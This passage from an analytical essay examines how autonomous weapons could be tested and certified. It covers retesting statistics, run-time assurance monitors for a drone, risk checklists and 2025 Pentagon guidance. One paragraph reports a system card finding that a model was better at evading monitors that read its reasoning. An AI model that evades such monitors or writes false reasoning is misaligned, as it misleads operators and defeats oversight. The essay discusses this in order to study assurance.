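Operators could calibrate their trust more easily if they understood how the machine reached its decisions. Ilachinski thought they would have to give up this understanding to get high performance, which he called a "fundamental tradeoff". His main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could not say why it chose its moves, and one move surprised Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes.

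Another of his examples shows that surprise is a poor guide to quality. A pawn sacrifice by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue stunned Garry Kasparov and changed how he played in later games. One of the computer's designers later suggested that a programming bug had caused the move. Lee was surprised by a brilliant move and Kasparov possibly by a mistake, but neither man could tell which it was from the move alone. An operator who sees a weapon do something unexpected would have the same problem and less time to think.

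Ilachinski's own report contains a counterexample to a strict trade-off. He notes in a footnote that IBM's Watson, which beat the two highest-ranked players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could also show users the steps that led to an answer and its confidence in each step.

Work in 2026 supports a weaker version of his claim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported that fully explaining the mechanisms inside a large model had proved difficult. His team had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. People can therefore learn something about how a powerful model works without reducing its performance, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

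The OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model's written reasoning is false, it could be worse than no explanation, because operators might rely on the machine more after reading it.

But operators can calibrate their trust without a full explanation of how the system works. In the example with smoke, they needed only the system's accuracy in each condition and a way to recognise the smoke. Understanding the internals matters more in untested conditions, where there are no accuracy figures.

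### Certifying a machine that keeps learning

Accuracy figures go out of date when the machine changes. Ilachinski argues that nobody can certify a learning system in a single "check in the box" moment, so it needs periodic retesting. He says the interval between tests should depend on the system's history and experience, but concedes that the formula is "as yet undetermined". The Defense Science Board likewise wrote that learning systems "will outgrow their initial verification and validation". It also warned that an enemy could mis-train them by staging misleading situations for them to learn from.

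Testers can estimate how many trials they need with the same statistics of failure-free trials that they use before fielding. Suppose the department wants 95% confidence that a weapon fails in fewer than 1% of engagements. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 trials without a failure support the claim, but only for that version of the software under the conditions tested. To make the same claim separately for clear air and for smoke, testers need 299 failure-free trials in each, or 598 in total.

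If the weapon relearned every month and no earlier evidence carried over, testers would need to run 299 trials on each version, or 3,588 a year. At ten live trials a day, each round would take 30 days, so testers would finish one version just as the next was ready.

On this schedule, even a weapon that failed only once in 1,000 engagements, a tenth of the failure rate the standard allows, would have a 97% chance of failing at least once during the year's trials. If a round includes one failure, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim.

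The assumption that no evidence carries over is extreme, and testers could do less testing by reusing results for unchanged parts of the system. The department could also let the weapon learn less often. With four updates a year, the total falls to 1,196 trials. The Defense Science Board described one option in which a deployed machine carries out only its trained behaviours. Frozen software would still need new tests when conditions changed, for example if the enemy introduced a new decoy.

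Operators also have to recalibrate their trust after an update. Suppose a new version of the machine in the example is right 70% of the time in clear air and 95% of the time in smoke. Its average rises from 75% to 82.5%, so a test of the machine alone would show an improvement. But a crew that still relied on it only in clear air would now be right 72.5% of the time, down from 82.5% before the update. Recertification would therefore have to include retraining the crew, or at least telling them where the new version is weaker.

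## Changing how autonomous weapons are tested

Testers who start over after every software update will soon run out of time. The working group that listed the obstacles to testing in 2015 therefore also proposed changing the process. Ilachinski reports six gaps the group found in existing practice and five goals it set for new methods.

### Six gaps and five goals

Engineers had no common way to write testable requirements for autonomous behaviour. They also had no standard models for following a system from research to testing, so they could not trace its capabilities back to its requirements. Test ranges and their staff were not ready for machines that learn. Operators would find it harder to step in when a brittle system failed if the system had become less predictable. Nobody could test a system fully before use, and the process had no way to check it during use. Testers also could not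 assume that evidence about one system applied to a similar one.

Ilachinski does not match the gaps to the goals, and some of them have no obvious partner.

| Gap | Closest goal |
|---|---|
| Verifiable requirements | Precise requirements, in mathematical form where possible |
| Modelling standards | Traceable evidence at every level of design |
| Test facilities and skills | No direct match, though combining results from simulations and live tests would help |
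| Operators' ability to compensate for brittleness | No direct match |
| Checks during use | Monitoring that predicts and corrects unwanted behaviour |
| Reuse of evidence | Cumulative test results and reusable arguments for safety |

The group set no goal for operators, which is surprising because it had named operators' trust as an obstacle. It left this out possibly because the same research body had a separate working group on how people and autonomous systems interact.

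The requirements goal is easy to meet for some behaviour. "Stay inside this boundary" becomes a condition on a drone's distance from the edge, which a computer can check at every moment. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a harder example, a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. If engineers write that the arm must not touch objects, it can't pick up the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm may encounter one that isn't on the list. If they write a very general requirement, the designer doesn't know what to build.

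### Spreading tests across development

The group wanted to replace the V model with a flatter process, in which engineers would verify and validate their work during and between the major stages. Most testing would happen before the finished system reached a test range. The last official tests would become "a final verification of the complete body of evidence", according to the memo Ilachinski quotes.

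For a drone, engineers might first check whether the boundary rule conflicts with another requirement, such as flying home by the shortest route. They could then run the flight software in a simulator, connect it to real motors and sensors, and fly the drone. At each step they would record whether the results met the requirement. Testers at the range could focus on conditions where the simulator and the real drone behaved differently.

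This would catch many errors while they were cheap to fix. But the early results come from models and separate parts, so the department could miss emergent behaviour if it cut its final tests because those results looked good.

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study proposed continuing to evaluate systems after they are fielded. Ilachinski reports that it called for operators to learn testing techniques and use them in routine training. Operators would then produce evidence under more varied conditions than a test range offers, although they may not record failures as carefully as professional testers do.

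### Keeping a drone inside a boundary

The group proposes run-time assurance to address the lack of checks during use. A simple mechanism monitors the complicated system and takes over if it is about to break a limit. Ilachinski describes this as moving the burden of testing to the simpler part.

Suppose a learning program flies a drone over a square area 200 metres on each side. A separate monitor, which does not learn, reads the drone's position and speed many times a second. It then calculates how much room the drone needs to stop before the edge:

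d = vτ + v²/(2a) + ε

Here v is the speed towards the edge, τ is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration and ε allows for error in the measured position. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the drone needs 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres.

The monitor does nothing while the drone is more than 65 metres from the edge. At 65 metres, it disconnects the learning program and gives control to a backup program, which brakes and hovers. The learning program can regain control once it proposes a course away from the edge.

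Testers only have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, and this evidence can remain valid after the learning program is updated if those parts stay the same. However, this setup restricts the drone's movement. At 20 metres per second, the drone can fly in any direction only in the middle 12% of the square. At 5 metres per second, it needs less than 11 metres to stop, so the share rises to about 80%.

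The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If a tailwind halves the deceleration, the drone needs 115 metres to stop and could cross the edge by as much as 50 metres. If an enemy feeds the drone false GPS signals, the monitor will use the wrong position, even though its calculation is correct. Tests before use still matter because they supply the numbers for the formula. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this step "threshold calibration".

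The backup also needs a safe action to take. A small drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, and a missile in its last second of flight may have no safe option. The boundary also doesn't stop the drone from attacking the wrong target inside it. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is a "significant challenge". It also warns that run-time assurance adds complexity and must itself be verified.

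A swarm is harder to monitor because no single vehicle has all the information. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes a monitor for surveillance swarms that use language models. The monitor relies on messages from the vehicles, so a late or missing message could leave it with wrong information about the mission. The design therefore includes explicit guarantees about the delivery and order of messages. The monitor was evaluated in simulation, where researchers can repeat a mission and deliberately introduce communication faults, but a real enemy may jam the radios in ways they didn't think of.

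### The "Trust V"

Run-time assurance does little to help operators decide when to rely on a machine. Ilachinski cites a framework that addresses this problem, Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger's "Trust V", which extends the V model with features and tests that build trust. An operator could ask the machine why it did something or what it will do next. Testers could compare its performance with a human expert's (called a Turing test in the framework). The machine could also report how trustworthy it currently is.

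Predictions are the easiest of these to check, because testers can record them and count how many match what the machine did. Explanations are harder to check, because a plausible reason may not be the real one. A machine's report of its own trustworthiness is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, where it is also most likely to be wrong.

### The studies Ilachinski asked for

Ilachinski's own proposals are for further studies, some much more specific than others. The one closest to testing is among the vaguest. He asks for new standards and practices for accrediting autonomous systems, and suggests drawing on lessons from complexity theory and agent-based modelling, but he doesn't name a lesson or give a procedure that testers could follow.

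Ilachinski's proposal for agent-based simulation is more useful. He asks how sensitive an autonomous system is to changes in its surroundings, and how a swarm's behaviour changes with its size. Researchers could run the same rules with 10, 100 and 1,000 simulated drones and look for the number at which they start to get in each other's way. Agent-based simulation is his speciality, and he cites his earlier models in support. He acknowledges that no general method connects the rules for individual robots to the group behaviour that designers want. A simulation can also reveal a problem only if it includes the cause. If the simulated radios never fail, for example, researchers won't find out what the swarm does when real ones fail.

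He also wants a common framework for describing autonomy. In January 2017 he suggested building on a stalled effort by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and on a 2012 outline by the Defense Science Board. By October, in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, he called the outline "far too shallow" and listed the NIST effort among those that were too general or had stalled. He now also asked for a set of mission metrics and a demonstration of how the framework would help the department buy systems. This made the task clearer for researchers, though he did not propose the metrics himself.

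A separate study would develop measures of effectiveness and performance. For a search drone, a measure of performance might be how accurately it identifies vehicles in photographs, and one of effectiveness might be how often it finds the right vehicle in time. Ilachinski lists functions that need measures, including coordination, survivability and workload, but gives no measures or passing scores.

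Ilachinski recommends wargames for developing ways to use autonomous systems and for exploring trust between people and machines. Wargames could show that commanders misunderstand a weapon, but a few games with human players can't show that its failure rate is low. He also proposes research on more specific questions about human-machine collaboration, such as what information an operator needs to control several vehicles and how much work the operator can handle.

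The October paper adds a study of training data. Ilachinski observes that government reports on AI had included little about how much data military systems would need, or what kind. He identifies this practical problem early, but leaves both questions to the study.

### CNA's list of risks

In 2021 CNA published *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study with a much more detailed list of things to check. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) started with 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including some by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on, then sorted the remaining 565 "risk elements" into 13 dimensions, such as command and control, human-machine teaming and the adequacy of testing. Two Navy offices sponsored the study. It came from Ilachinski's employer, but that doesn't show that his recommendations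 led to it.

Each element is a question, such as whether the system can communicate a malfunction to its operator. Buyers can turn the question into a contract requirement, and a commander can ask it before a mission. If the answer is no, someone has to reduce the risk or accept it. Stumborg and colleagues stress that the elements are considerations and that not every system has to satisfy all of them.

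The list gives engineers a better starting point for requirements than a principle such as "responsible AI". But most elements have yes-or-no answers, which aren't enough for a tester. A drone that reports 60% of its malfunctions within a minute and one that reports 99% within a second can both communicate malfunctions, so someone still has to choose the passing score. Stumborg and colleagues also left out concerns about autonomy that weren't legal or ethical, so the list doesn't fully cover whether a weapon works well. The questions on test adequacy take up only about two of the appendix's roughly 40 pages.

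### The guidance of 2025

*Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes recommendations that overlap with several of the old gaps. It calls for shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. It also recommends placing operators with developers early, and having testers and operators revise performance metrics together as the system changes. Finally, it proposes adapting test-safety rules written for crewed vehicles, because losing an empty drone does not carry the same risk to life.

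CNAS differs from Ilachinski on definitions. It would have officials look for characteristics that make a system hard to test or maintain, rather than wait for a comprehensive definition of autonomy. This seems more practical because testers need to know, for example, whether a weapon learns after fielding, and they can find that out without agreeing on what "autonomy" means.

The Pentagon's guidance comes closest to the standards Ilachinski wanted. The department issued a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and one on autonomous systems that September. The September guidebook matches at least 16 methods to particular problems and gives the costs and limits of each. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, which is close to the working group's flatter process. It covers run-time assurance at length, mainly as a way to let testers try riskier behaviour without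 losing the vehicle. It also recommends assurance cases, structured arguments that connect a safety claim to the evidence for it.

An assurance case for the drone would connect the claim that it stays inside the boundary to the braking tests, the checks on its position sensor and the verification of the monitor. After an update, engineers could see which evidence no longer supported the claim. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, built a software tool that regenerates assurance cases whenever a formal specification or its verification results change. The tool helps engineers reuse evidence, but so far the team has implemented only the design stage of its framework. If a new battery makes the drone heavier, someone still has to repeat the braking tests. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into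 defence, likewise calls for new evidence after every update, retraining run or sensor replacement.

The guidebook mostly confirms that the other gaps remain. The Department of Defense describes test infrastructure as outdated, and realistic simulation tools as undeveloped or "in their infancy". Most of the few existing test capabilities each serve only one programme, the duplication CNAS wanted to avoid. Requirements are still often too broad, too narrow or untestable. Suitable data remain scarce, and measures of how well people and machines work together are not yet mature. A decade after the working group's memo, testers have more methods to choose from but often lack the facilities and data to use them.

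The guidebook also states that it "is not a directive". A programme manager can therefore ignore its advice without breaking a rule, unless another policy or a contract requires the same thing.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The guidebook comes from the office for developmental testing, which deals with systems that engineers are still working on. A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials under realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut about half its staff, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

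The staff cut at the operational test office matters for weapons that change after fielding. Under the testing rules of the current Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reproduces in its guidebook, the office directs the extra testing of any new operating state after an update. The armed service that owns the weapon must also coordinate with the office on monitoring for changes that call for more tests. With half its former staff, the office has less capacity for this work, while frequent software updates create more of it. The armed services run most of the trials themselves, however, so the staff cut alone doesn't show that anyone has cancelled or weakened a test of an autonomous weapon.

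There is also little evidence that weapon programmes use the new guidance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites the developmental test office, so researchers at least know of the office's work. Better evidence would be a programme's test plan that adopted one of the recommended methods, or a review in which officials delayed a weapon because its evidence was insufficient.
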